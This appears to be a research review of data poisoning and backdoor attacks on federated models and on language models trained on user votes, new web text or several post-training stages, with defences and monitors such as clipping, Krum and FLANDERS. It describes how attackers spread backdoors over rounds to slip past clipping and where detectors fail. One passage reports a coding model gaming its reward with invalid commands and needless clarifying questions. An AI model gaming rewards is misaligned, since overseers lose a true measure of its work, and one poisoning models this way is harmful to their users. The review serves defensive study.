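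The two camps also tend to measure different harms. The best evidence of robustness is about general accuracy, while the best evidence of vulnerability is about backdoors.

### Clipping against a small attacker

Sun and colleagues made an early case for robustness. In their experiment on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, attackers tried to make the model read certain people's sevens as ones. The attackers did much better when they controlled 3.3 per cent of participants (about 112 people) than when they controlled 0.33 per cent (about 11). Sun and colleagues concluded that attacks weaken as the compromised share falls below 1 per cent.

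They then tested clipping with one attacker in every round, which knew the limit and kept its updates just within it. In most rounds, at least 90 per cent of honest updates had a size below 2, so a limit of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged. That limit stopped the attack with almost no loss of main-task accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop the attack, but combining it with a little random noise weakened the attack. The defence therefore depends on setting the right limit, and Sun and colleagues offered no rule for doing so.

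Clipping is also harder to enforce under secure aggregation, because the server cannot check whether an individual update is within the limit. Participants would have to prove this cryptographically, and in 2019 researchers were still looking for an efficient way to do so.

Two features of the experiment helped the defender. The backdoor had to work on about 300 images in 30 people's handwriting, and planting it became harder as the number of people grew. Honest participants could also hold correctly labelled examples of the same sevens, so their training counteracted the backdoor. Sun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who expects to return in later rounds, as every attacker can in continuous training, could do better under a clipping limit.

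### Backdoors on rare inputs

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) responded with backdoors for inputs that honest participants almost never have. They made an image classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, a digit classifier read sevens from old Swedish church records as ones, and a text classifier label praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Across five tasks with between 200 and 80,000 participants, they found that compromising 0.5 to 1 per cent of participants was enough.

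They also tested clipping, added noise and three methods that favour typical updates (Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA), with one attacker in every tenth round. Attackers who could alter their updates directly got past all five. Attackers who could only alter their training data got past clipping and RFA, but Krum stopped them, as did Multi-Krum in the image task. Clipping may have failed because each contribution added a small part of the backdoor.

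The attack worked less well when honest participants also held some of the rare examples with correct labels, though it was still fairly strong when they held half. An attacker therefore does best with inputs nobody else has, which also limits the harm. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues accept that these backdoors would not affect many users, but they worry that the harm would fall on small groups, such as people with unusual handwriting.

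Strict filters can harm the same groups. When ten honest participants held correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, Krum never selected their updates. In another test, one honest participant had 588 extra pictures of planes from WOW, another airline. Krum rejected that participant's updates along with the attacker's, and the model remained poor at recognising WOW planes.

A theorem in the same paper explains why backdoors are hard to rule out. It starts from a known weakness of neural networks, which is that slightly altering an input can make a model misclassify it. If a model has this weakness then, under certain conditions, changing the weights in just one layer can create a backdoor, and the change need be no larger than

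$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{k}}{\rho}$$

Here *W* is the layer's original weights and *W′* is the altered ones. *k* is the number of rare inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong, and *ε* is how far someone would have to alter those inputs to fool the original model. *ρ* measures how distinct the layer's internal responses to different inputs are. If the attacker targets a quarter as many inputs, the upper limit on the weight change halves, so a backdoor for a few inputs may need only a small change. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that someone who controls a tiny share of participants could move the model to them.

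In the result most relevant to continuous training, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues varied how often the attacker took part, down to one attack every 100 rounds. Rarer attacks took longer to plant the backdoor, but still succeeded if training lasted long enough. With ten participants per round, that lowest frequency would make malicious updates 0.1 per cent of all contributions. But each one would have about a tenth of the weight in its round, far more than a single phone has in a round of thousands.

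### What it costs to control many phones

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) made the most detailed case that deployed systems are robust. Two of its four authors worked at Google, so they knew production systems well, but Google also had an interest in the result.

They distinguish between two kinds of attacker. One can change the data on a phone but not the software that computes the update. They argue that such an attacker could realistically reach at most 0.1 per cent of phones. The other breaks into the phone and can submit any numbers as its update, and they put the limit for this attacker at 0.01 per cent. Among a billion phones, these limits would still allow a million with poisoned data or 100,000 under an attacker's full control.

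An attacker could buy 100,000 phones at about $25 each, or $2.5 million in total, and unlock their operating systems. The attacker could instead rent access to phones that criminals have already infected, or compromise a popular app and use it to exploit security holes. The infected phones would then have to avoid detection by antivirus software and Google's checks for tampering. The attacker might also need a skilled team to keep the malicious code working as the app and its training tasks changed.

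Shejwalkar and colleagues add that anyone with that much access to people's phones could make money more directly through stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware. This is a good argument against a purely financial motive, but it applies less to someone who wants to influence what a keyboard suggests or to damage a competitor, a motive they also mention.

The two limits are expert judgements, not measurements of real attacks. They come from discussions at a Google workshop in 2020 and from the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*.

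### Accuracy losses at these shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted poisoning on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and Purchase (shopping records). They simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 participants over 500 or 1,000 rounds, with 25 or 50 participants in each round. The next table gives the model's accuracy when the server averaged the updates without any defence.

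| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of participants | Full control, 0.01% of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. Its results section reports different FEMNIST losses, about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 points for full control, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

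Simple defences reduced the damage further. With clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, attacks at realistic shares of compromised participants reduced accuracy by no more than 1 point on any dataset. Even with 1 per cent of participants compromised, the loss was below 1 point in most settings. Clipping protected the models about as well as the more elaborate methods and took much less computation. Multi-Krum compares every update with every other, so doubling the number of participants in a round roughly quadruples the computation.

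Attackers who could only poison data also needed a lot of it. In the main tests, each had 20,000 or 50,000 false examples, whereas an honest participant had about 20 to 50 images in the two image datasets. When Shejwalkar and colleagues reduced the amount to 100 times the honest average, the damage on those datasets was negligible with attackers making up to 1 per cent of participants. Limiting how much data each participant may use would therefore be an easy defence against this kind of attack.

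### How far this answers the worry about continuous training

The results without a defence are less reassuring for a model that keeps training. An attacker with full control could submit an update of practically unlimited size, and Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the model learns nothing more once the server selects one such attacker. But they reported the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, which could have come before the first attack.

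At a share of 0.01 per cent, the FEMNIST run would include only about 2.5 malicious contributions on average, and there is about an 8 per cent chance that it would include none. If the operator kept training, the model would eventually be ruined, however accurate it had been. Larger rounds would ruin it sooner. At the same share, 48 per cent of rounds in the keyboard example include an attacker, so an undefended model would probably fail within the first few rounds. This result is a reason to clip updates. It doesn't predict what would happen to Gboard, because Google clips updates when it trains with differential privacy.

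Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran a longer test of the defences, lasting 5,000 rounds, in which the attacker fully controlled 0.1 per cent of participants. The attack did not affect Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and the model lost less than 5 points of accuracy with clipping. Since the compromised share was ten times what they consider realistic, this is good evidence that untargeted poisoning does not gradually destroy a defended model. But a loss approaching 5 points would still matter. They also argue that a drop from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 per cent would be significant for a commercial service, and hard to notice because the operator would not know that 85 per cent was possible.

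The study does not test backdoors, which are the greater concern in continuous training because they can survive in weights that honest participants rarely change. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that results do not carry over between backdoors and attacks on general accuracy. They write that mislabelling training examples can plant a backdoor despite leading defences, but does not affect general accuracy even without a defence.

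They also assume that the operator already keeps out fake accounts. They argue that if an attacker could run millions of them, the operator should fix its identity checks before using federated learning. That is sensible advice, but the 0.1 and 0.01 per cent limits therefore apply only where those checks work.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons have made some test conditions more realistic. *BackFed* starts its attacks after the model has converged and selects attackers at random. The attackers can contribute for 300 rounds, and 300 rounds of honest training follow. The next table compares ordinary averaging with clipping. Success rates are averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and lifespan is the number of rounds after the attack in which the success rate stayed above 50 per cent.

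| Type of trigger | Dataset | Success, averaging | Success, clipping | Lifespan, averaging | Lifespan, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 48.9% | 263 | 127 |
| Fixed pattern | FEMNIST | 65.2% | 66.9% | 48 | 51 |
| Rare inputs | CIFAR-10 | 46.6% | 46.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Rare inputs | FEMNIST | 91.6% | 93.8% | 198 | 184 |
| Optimised (IBA) | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 299 | 299 |
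| Optimised (IBA) | FEMNIST | 97.6% | 98.0% | 299 | 299 |

Clipping did little to stop attackers who contributed repeatedly, but it worked very well against those who tried to plant the backdoor in a single round with enlarged updates. Their success rate fell from 99.4 per cent to zero on CIFAR-10, and from 87.6 to 0.5 per cent on handwriting. An attacker who faces clipping therefore has good reason to spread the attack over many rounds.

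The results for IBA, an attack that calculates its trigger to fool the model, need some caution because part of its success does not depend on access to training. On CIFAR-10, its triggers fooled the model up to 60 per cent of the time before any poisoning began.

A bigger limitation is that *BackFed* assumes 10 per cent of participants are compromised, which is 1,000 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for fully controlled phones. Its results show where clipping fails against a large attacker, but provide little evidence about how well it works against one with 100 phones in a million.

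Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, retested well-known attacks on images, text and tables under more practical conditions, with participants that differed in data, computing power and connection quality. The attacks became less stable and depended more on the dataset, and several either lost their effect or noticeably lowered main-task accuracy. They conclude that idealised tests often overstate the risk, and that a high success rate in the final round does not by itself show that an attack is dangerous.

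They illustrate the problem with 100 participants, ten of them selected per round. Some attacks require at least four attackers in a round, and someone would need to control about 70 of the 100 participants to have a 99 per cent chance of that. They also calculate that an attack has only a 0.001 per cent chance of lasting five rounds in a row, but that is the chance of a single participant being selected in five particular rounds. An attacker who controlled ten of the 100 would have at least one participant in each of those rounds about 13 per cent of the time, and long training would offer many such chances.

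Chen and colleagues also surveyed the software that companies offer for federated learning. Seven of nine products listed no specific protection against poisoning. Most support differential privacy, which includes clipping, so systems built with them may still have some defense. But operators cannot assume that the software protects them by default.

In their review *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) examined attacks that divide a backdoor's trigger among several participants. Earlier researchers had attributed the attacks' success to dividing the trigger. Lian and colleagues used 875 training runs to separate that effect from the effect of having more attackers. Going from one attacker to four or 14 raised the success rate in every trial, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the setting. Dividing the trigger without changing the number of attackers usually made much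 less difference.

One of their experiments compared adding attackers with letting one attacker contribute repeatedly, using enlarged malicious updates. After 100 further rounds of honest training, the success rate was 22.8 points higher with four attackers who had each contributed once than with one who had contributed once. A single attacker who had contributed four times came within 6.1 points of the four. Contributing repeatedly can therefore largely replace controlling more participants, at least when the server does not clip updates.

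Lian and colleagues recommend that researchers report how many malicious updates actually reach the model, because the share of compromised participants alone does not determine that number. They also found that 12 of the 19 attack studies they reviewed reported no period of honest training after the attack. A high success rate in those studies shows that the backdoor works while attackers keep contributing, but not whether it lasts after they stop.

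The most useful missing experiment is a backdoor attack by about 0.01 per cent of participants, over many thousands of rounds, on a model trained with clipped updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested realistic shares of malicious participants but did not test backdoors. *BackFed* tested backdoors against clipping, with malicious participants making up 10 per cent of the total. Until someone runs the missing experiment, assessing the risk to a keyboard app with many users depends on estimating how fast honest training removes a backdoor.

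### Circumstances that would raise the risk

The case for robustness is weakest when a single compromise gives an attacker many phones. Apps often include components written by other companies, so malicious code in a popular component could reach a large share of a keyboard's users. *XFED* (2026) argues that hiding malware on real devices is a more realistic way to control a significant share of participants than creating fake ones, and cites real cases of such malware. In the attack it proposes, each infected phone prepares its own malicious update without contacting the others, so the attacker does not have to coordinate them.

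If such malware controlled 1 per cent of the phones behind a keyboard model, an average round of 6,500 phones would include 65 infected ones. A backdoor needs about 231 clipped contributions by the earlier estimate, and the attacker could supply that many in four rounds. Losing 1 per cent of the effect per round would no longer prevent the attack. However, the malware would first have to break through the phone's protections, because infecting one app does not automatically give control over another app's training.

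Shejwalkar and colleagues think an insider at the app's developer could more plausibly reach 10 per cent or more of phones. They point out that such a person could probably control the training server too. Defences against malicious participants would then be of little use.

Reaching a given share of the participants costs an attacker less when the population is small. Gboard's model for Portugal is trained on roughly 830,000 phones, so a share of 0.01 per cent would be 83 phones, or about $2,100 at $25 each. A share of 0.1 per cent would cost about $21,000, and 1 per cent about $210,000. The attacker would still have to get past Google's checks and maintain the malicious software, but the price of the phones would no longer be much of an obstacle. A percentage limit on the attacker's share can therefore be realistic for a worldwide population but too low for a regional one.

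Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that when organisations train a model together, an attacker is unlikely to gain direct control of an organisation's updates, because of contracts, criminal law and professionally maintained software. They tested only poisoned data, with 50 organisations, and found no effect even when all the compromised users belonged to one organisation.

That result does not carry over to a group of four. If every organisation has the same amount of data, one in a group of 50 has 2 per cent of the weight, while one in a group of four has 25 per cent. A single malicious member of the smaller group therefore exceeds every realistic share proposed for phones, so the group's security depends on whether each member can be trusted. Contracts may deter a bank or hospital from attacking its partners, but they offer less protection against a disloyal employee or an undetected intruder.

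### The record of real attacks

No one appears to have publicly documented a case of poisoning in a deployed federated model. In *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues (2025) promise "documented incidents" from healthcare, finance and other fields, but they name none in their abstract.

The lack of known cases fits the argument that these attacks are expensive and that criminals have better options, but it is weak evidence of safety because a successful attack could easily go unnoticed. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) points out that neither the server nor the developers can access the training data, which leaves them few ways to detect poisoning. An operator might blame a small loss of accuracy on a difficult task, and a backdoor for rare inputs might affect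 too few people for anyone to see a pattern.

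## Models that learn from their users' feedback

People who rate a chatbot's answers, correct its mistakes or accept its suggestions can contribute whenever they like and return within minutes, whereas a phone that helps to train a keyboard has to wait until the server selects it. The chatbot's operator decides afterwards which contributions to use for training and how much weight to give them.

### Users choose how often to take part

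Suppose a service has a million users, and in one week 10,000 of them rate one answer each while another user rates 200. That user supplies about 2 per cent of the week's ratings. If the service instead selected raters uniformly at random, each user would supply an average of 0.0001 per cent, so the 2 per cent share is nearly 20,000 times as large.

In general, an attacker with *b* accounts who submits *v* ratings from each supplies this share of the training data:

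$$\frac{b\,v\,k}{b\,v\,k + H\,h}$$

*H* is the number of honest ratings, and *k* and *h* are the fractions of malicious and honest ratings that the operator keeps. If the operator counts at most five ratings per account, the example user's share of the ratings falls from 2 per cent to 0.05 per cent. But an attacker with 40 accounts would still reach 2 per cent, so the cap has the same weakness as Gboard's timer. A filter that removes 90 per cent of the malicious ratings and 5 per cent of the honest ones would reduce the 2 per cent share to about 0.2 per cent.

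A malicious user's share of the feedback also depends on how much honest feedback there is. Few people bother to rate an answer, but everyone who uses a coding assistant accepts or ignores its suggestions. An operator that trains a model on this behaviour gets far more data from honest users, so one persistent attacker contributes a smaller share.

### Which language models learn from users today

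The clearest example is Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day and that Cursor trains it on which suggestions users accept and reject. Cursor needs one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. If all of the roughly 33 million requests made in two hours counted equally in training, one user would have to make about 3,300 of them, or about one every two seconds, to supply 0.01 per cent of the data.

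An attacker interested in one rare kind of suggestion needs much less. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing if it stays silent. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Training therefore favours suggestions that users accept more than 25 per cent of the time. Suppose honest programmers accept a certain suggestion 20 per cent of the time, so the model should learn to withhold it. If attackers always accept it, they need to supply just over 6.25 per cent of the responses to that suggestion to push the average above 25 per cent. That is 63 of 1,000 responses, or three if there are only 40. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, and three responses among millions might have no noticeable effect on the model.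 Still, the attackers' share of the feedback on the targeted behaviour matters more than their share of all feedback.

Feedback can also teach a model unwanted behaviour without any attacker. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer, Cursor's larger coding model. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. It later learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

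Cursor argues that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get work done and respond badly when the model fails them. This is reasonable for honest users, but an attacker's responses serve a different goal, so a rising reward would not necessarily mean a better model. Neither of Cursor's accounts discusses malicious users.

Cursor's approach is unusual. According to its account of Tab, most other providers train on fixed datasets or on paid raters' judgements, and release a new model every few months. GitHub, for example, has improved the edit suggestions in its Copilot assistant through a series of major model updates.

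As of early 2026, the best-known chatbots did not learn while people were using them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that the weights of a model such as Claude stay fixed while it is in use. A company may collect feedback, train a new version on it, test that version and release it. The article concedes that companies disclose little about how often they do this. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, also from early 2026, adds that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights. If every such comment changed them, malicious users could easily teach the chatbot to be racist.

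A chatbot that remembers a user's name usually stores it as text and looks it up later. Attackers can corrupt this memory too, and so can ordinary use. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) introduces a set of everyday conversations for testing whether they gradually corrupt what a personal assistant stores about its user. But a false note in one person's assistant does not change the model that everyone else uses, and someone can delete the note, whereas there is no reliable way to remove a single harmful pattern from a model's weights.

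For most chatbots, then, malicious feedback can affect other users only through a new release. An attacker gets fewer chances than with Cursor, but has weeks or months to prepare for each one.

People often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an early case of users corrupting a model. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016, intending it to learn more as more people talked to it (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Within a day it was posting offensive messages. Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, blamed a coordinated attack by some users but did not explain how it worked. According to PCWorld, many people suspected that users had told Tay to repeat their words, and that it also added those words to its vocabulary. Repetition would explain offensive posts even if Tay had learned nothing, so the case is weak evidence of poisoned training.

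### What one user's votes can change

Operators have had reasons to consider user feedback fairly safe. Each user casts only a small share of the votes, and users can rate a model's answers but cannot write them. Many researchers also believed that training on ratings changes a model's tone and style but not its factual knowledge.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), from MIT and IBM, challenged these assumptions in *LLM Hypnosis*. They studied an attacker who has an ordinary account and can only write prompts and vote answers up or down. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an openly available model with seven billion parameters, and checked their findings on the similarly sized Qwen 2.5-7B. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 ratings were malicious, and the rest came from a public collection.

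The attacker tried to make Zephyr present an invented animal as real, repeat false financial news, or write code that skips a standard security check. The next table shows how often Zephyr gave the answer the attacker wanted when prompted normally afterwards.

| What the attacker promoted | Choosing between two answers | Writing its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 65% (5% before) | No clear effect |
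| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 60 per cent after the attack with the invented animal.

The insecure code is the most worrying result, because people normally ask a model to write code rather than choose between two versions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than accept a new fact. Many programs already contain this insecure pattern, but nothing in the model's earlier training supported the invented animal.

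False claims rarely appeared in the answers that the model wrote itself. Malicious ratings had no clear effect on these answers even when they made up 2,000 of 5,000 ratings. When they made up 5,000 of 10,000, false claims appeared in 16 per cent of answers. An attacker who could write the training examples directly got a false claim into 93 per cent of written answers with only 200 of 2,000 examples. Restricting users to votes therefore offers some protection, though not for code.

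### Does more honest feedback dilute the attack?

Hillel and colleagues also varied the amount of ordinary feedback in the financial news test. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time. They conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of malicious ratings and much less on their share of the feedback. They suggest that, as in federated models after convergence, ordinary contributions do little to counteract attackers who all aim for the same change.

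If this holds at larger scale, a big service's size would not protect it, because a fixed number of votes would work however many honest people took part. The experiment tested 100 ratings among 10,000, or about 1 per cent. It did not test 100 among a million, which would be 0.01 per cent, the share of phones in the keyboard example.

The ordinary ratings also came from a general collection, so few were about the attacker's subject. On a real service, other people would ask about the stock market and vote for correct answers. Their votes would counter the attacker's most on popular subjects and hardly at all on obscure ones, just as backdoors in federated models last longest on inputs that nobody else has.

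The training method also made a large difference. The main results used KTO, which learns from single up or down votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, the reported effect on the invented animal was 11 per cent for choosing an answer and 5 per cent for writing one. Hillel and colleagues call the two methods comparable, but 11 per cent is far below the 65 per cent reported with KTO.

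The researchers did not test a real service. They constructed the record of votes themselves, after checking that the models would write the false answers often enough for a user to vote on them. They trained each model on this record without the filters a company might use, and did not test whether later honest feedback would reverse the change. The study shows that votes alone can alter a small model's behaviour for all its users, but it does not measure how many votes an attacker would need against a commercial chatbot or how long the effect would last.

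### Repeating false claims in new training text

Users can also influence a model through what they write. To keep a language model up to date, an operator may train it further on newly collected text, which is called continual pretraining. Here too, anyone can contribute, even without an account with the operator, and the operator's filters determine what reaches the model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) show in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that someone can plant material on a large scale through public discussion pages on other people's websites. They also introduce a method for estimating how much of it survives when a developer collects and filters web pages.

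In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested what happens when false claims do get through. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 well-known facts, written in the style of news reports, forum posts and other common kinds of text. Some statements were true, while others gave a plausible wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France.

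| False statements in the training text | Questions answered with the false claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55%, and up to about 64% |

According to the paper's abstract, more than 55 per cent of answers flipped when 50 to 100 per cent of the text was false. But in the detailed results, this happened only when at least 90 per cent of the text was false.

False answers mostly replaced correct ones, while the share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25 to 35 per cent. Models often kept preferring the correct answer for a long period of training and then switched within a short one. When all the text was false, a shift appeared after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. This pattern is worrying for continuous training because an operator might see little change in one test and a large change in the next.

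The conditions behind these shares are far from ordinary. The models were trained only on statements about the facts in question, and each fact appeared hundreds of times. In a normal update, those facts would make up a tiny part of the text, and the rest would help preserve what the model had already learned. An attacker would also struggle to make half of all new statements about the capital of France false.

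A few dozen posts might make up half of everything written in a month about an obscure company or a person who is rarely in the news. The 50 per cent result is more relevant to such subjects, although Churina and colleagues tested only established facts and did not mix them with ordinary text.

An operator would probably have noticed the damage in this experiment. Scores on a test of common sense fell sharply at every level of poisoning, and heavily trained models sometimes justified their false answers with repetitive fragments. Training on true statements alone caused only a modest decline. Fewer false claims mixed into varied text might be harder to detect, but they might also have much less effect.

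### Small doses at several stages

A chatbot's training has several stages, each with its own data. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers and then train it on people's preferences between answers. An attacker who can contribute more than once might add a little malicious data at each stage.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one Llama model and three Qwen models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker planted a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests when a certain phrase appeared. In the fine-tuning stage, the attacker altered some of the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse, and in the preference stage, reversed some of the preferences.

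Altering 90 of the refusal examples (2 per cent) was enough to produce a success rate above 90 per cent immediately after fine-tuning. Clean preference training then reduced this rate to almost zero. The next table gives the final success rates for the smallest model when preference training used DPO.

| Refusal examples altered | Preferences reversed | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
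| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that dividing a fixed budget between stages works better than using it all on one. The advantage over preferences alone is fairly small in this table. The percentages refer to different datasets, so adding them doesn't give a true total. The last row suggests that the later stage matters more.

The results with PPO are stronger evidence that attacks can combine. In that method, developers train a separate model to predict people's preferences and then use its scores to train the chatbot. Reversing 5 per cent of the preferences had almost no effect by itself, and poisoning only the fine-tuning data had almost no effect after clean preference training. Combining the two attacks largely succeeded in the larger models but not in the smallest one. Clean preference training had therefore made the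 backdoor from fine-tuning inactive without removing it completely, much as some backdoors in federated models fade and return.

Small attacks do not always add up, because honest training between two attacks can undo the first, as it can in federated learning. When a clean DPO stage came between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO, the backdoor from fine-tuning faded so much that the PPO stage could not revive it.

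The experiments cover one pass through two or three stages, whereas a model that keeps learning from users may go through many rounds of preference training. Operators can reduce their exposure to malicious voters by using fewer human ratings. Some training methods score answers with automatic checks, such as running a program to see whether it works, and malicious voters cannot influence that part of the training.

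### What a defence can guarantee

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask when an operator can be sure that a model will recover from repeated attacks. In their setting, datasets arrive one after another. At each step, the operator looks for parameters that fit the newest dataset without moving too far from the previous model:

$$w_t = \arg\min_{w} \left\{ \text{error on dataset } t \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert w - w_{t-1} \rVert^2_{H_t} \right\}$$

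*w_t* stands for the parameters after training on dataset *t*, and *H_t* sets how strongly the operator resists changes to each parameter. Strong resistance limits the damage from a poisoned dataset but also slows learning from clean ones.

The paper's first result is that no choice of *H_t* can guarantee that the model's error will shrink to the lowest possible level if an attacker poisons a fixed fraction of all datasets, such as one in ten, for as long as training continues. This holds if the attacker consistently shifts the data in one direction, or adds noise with no limit on its size. A consistent shift works because the operator cannot distinguish it from a real change in the data. If one batch of feedback in ten suddenly favours a certain product, the operator may not be able to tell from the ratings alone whether tastes have changed or someone has organised a campaign.

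The outlook is better if the number of poisoned datasets stays fixed while training goes on. An unusually large update is a warning sign, but it could be either an attack or an honest dataset correcting an earlier attack. Hu and Duan therefore compare the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. If the difference is too large, the operator discards both. With *K* poisoned datasets out of *T*, the remaining error is then at most proportional to

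$$\frac{K^2}{T}$$

This limit falls to a tenth if the model trains on ten times as many datasets, and quadruples if the number of poisoned datasets doubles. Ten poisoned datasets out of 100 give a limit of 1 unit, and ten out of 1,000 give 0.1. If the attacker keeps poisoning a tenth of all datasets, the limit rises to 10 units at 1,000 datasets and keeps growing as training continues, so it provides no guarantee.

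Hu and Duan tested the check on two image classifiers, each trained on 100 datasets, ten of them poisoned. The check detected every attack, even in a test where accuracy looked stable throughout.

The proofs apply to simple linear models in which the correct answer never changes and the attacker alters only the labels. A more important difference with user feedback is that a batch of ratings from thousands of people will often include a few malicious ones, so nearly every dataset is slightly poisoned. A defence that discards suspicious datasets would either miss the attack or throw away most of the feedback.

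Hu and Duan prove that a model can learn even when every dataset contains poisoned data, provided the poison is limited in size and does not push the model in any consistent direction. This guarantee does not cover someone who votes for the same false claim every day, because those votes all push in one direction. The damage may still be small if malicious ratings shift each update only slightly, because it could level off, as the effect of missed updates can in federated learning.

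## Monitoring participants, updates and the model between releases

Hu and Duan's results suggest that a training rule alone cannot guarantee recovery from an attacker who keeps pushing a model the same way, so an operator also has to look for signs of an attack. The operator can examine the updates in each round, each participant's record over many rounds, and the model's behaviour.

### Single updates

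The server can measure an update's size, its direction (which parameters it raises and which it lowers) and its distance from the other updates in the round. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Spatial-temporal Analysis of Local Model Updates* (2021) reports a simulation with 50 participants, 34 per cent of whom were malicious or had noisy data. The updates from these 34 per cent clearly diverged from the rest, so the server could group similar updates in each round and discard the outliers.

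These checks catch crude attacks, such as random numbers or greatly enlarged updates. They are much weaker against an attacker who imitates honest participants. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes an experiment in which attackers who controlled 10 per cent of the devices planted a backdoor despite anomaly detectors on the server. The malicious updates looked and behaved much like honest ones.

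The checks also flag honest people whose data are unusual or poor. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Federated Learning to Exclude Clients with Poisoned Data* (2022), the server repeatedly expelled suspicious participants from a group of 400. It eventually removed all 160 who had poisoned data, but also 130 of the 240 who had clean data. The paper justifies removing those 130 on the grounds that their data were poorer than the data of the participants who stayed. But in a keyboard app, someone's data could count as poorer simply because they write in a minority dialect.

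### Participants over time

If the server can recognise returning participants, it can look for behaviour that is suspicious only when repeated. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) uses past updates to separate malicious participants from those who merely have bad data. FLDetector, an older method, predicts each participant's next update from its previous ones. It flags a participant whose updates differ from the predictions in several rounds, according to *FedRecover* (2022).

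Another method needs only the loss that each participant reports after training. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026), the server gives a participant less weight for several rounds if its loss suddenly departs from the trend. The malicious participant in the test reported erratic losses, which made it easy to spot. A more careful attacker could report plausible losses, because the server cannot check them.

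### Predicting the next update

Gabrielli and colleagues developed a detector called FLANDERS, which treats the models that participants send as a time series. The server arranges each round's models in a table, Θ, with a row for every parameter and a column for every participant. It predicts the table for round *t* from the previous one:

$$\hat{\Theta}_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B$$

*A* describes how the parameters tend to change together from one round to the next, and *B* does the same for the participants. The server chooses both to fit recent rounds as closely as possible. It then scores each participant *c* by the squared distance between the model it sent, *θ_c*, and the predicted one:

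$$s_c = \lVert \theta_c - \hat{\theta}_c \rVert^2$$

Suppose the prediction for two parameters is 0.50 and 0.20. A participant who sends 0.51 and 0.19 scores 0.0002, while one who sends 0.60 and 0.05 scores 0.0325. The server averages the models with the lowest scores and discards the rest. Before the next prediction, it replaces each discarded model with an earlier one from the same participant or with the current shared model. Otherwise, the detector would start to treat the attacker's behaviour as normal.

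Gabrielli and colleagues tested FLANDERS against untargeted poisoning on four image datasets. All 100 participants took part in each of 50 rounds, and the malicious ones changed from round to round. When 60 or 80 per cent were malicious, the detector caught every malicious update and discarded no honest ones. With 80 per cent malicious, a digit classifier reached 75 to 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 11 to 21 per cent with plain averaging.

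The detector was less reliable when only 20 per cent were malicious. It still caught every malicious update from three of the four attacks. The fourth attack optimises its updates to do as much damage as possible. The detector caught all of these updates on CIFAR-100 and 58 per cent on CIFAR-10, but only 13 per cent on the two simplest datasets, which is less than the 20 per cent it would have caught by discarding a fifth of all updates at random.

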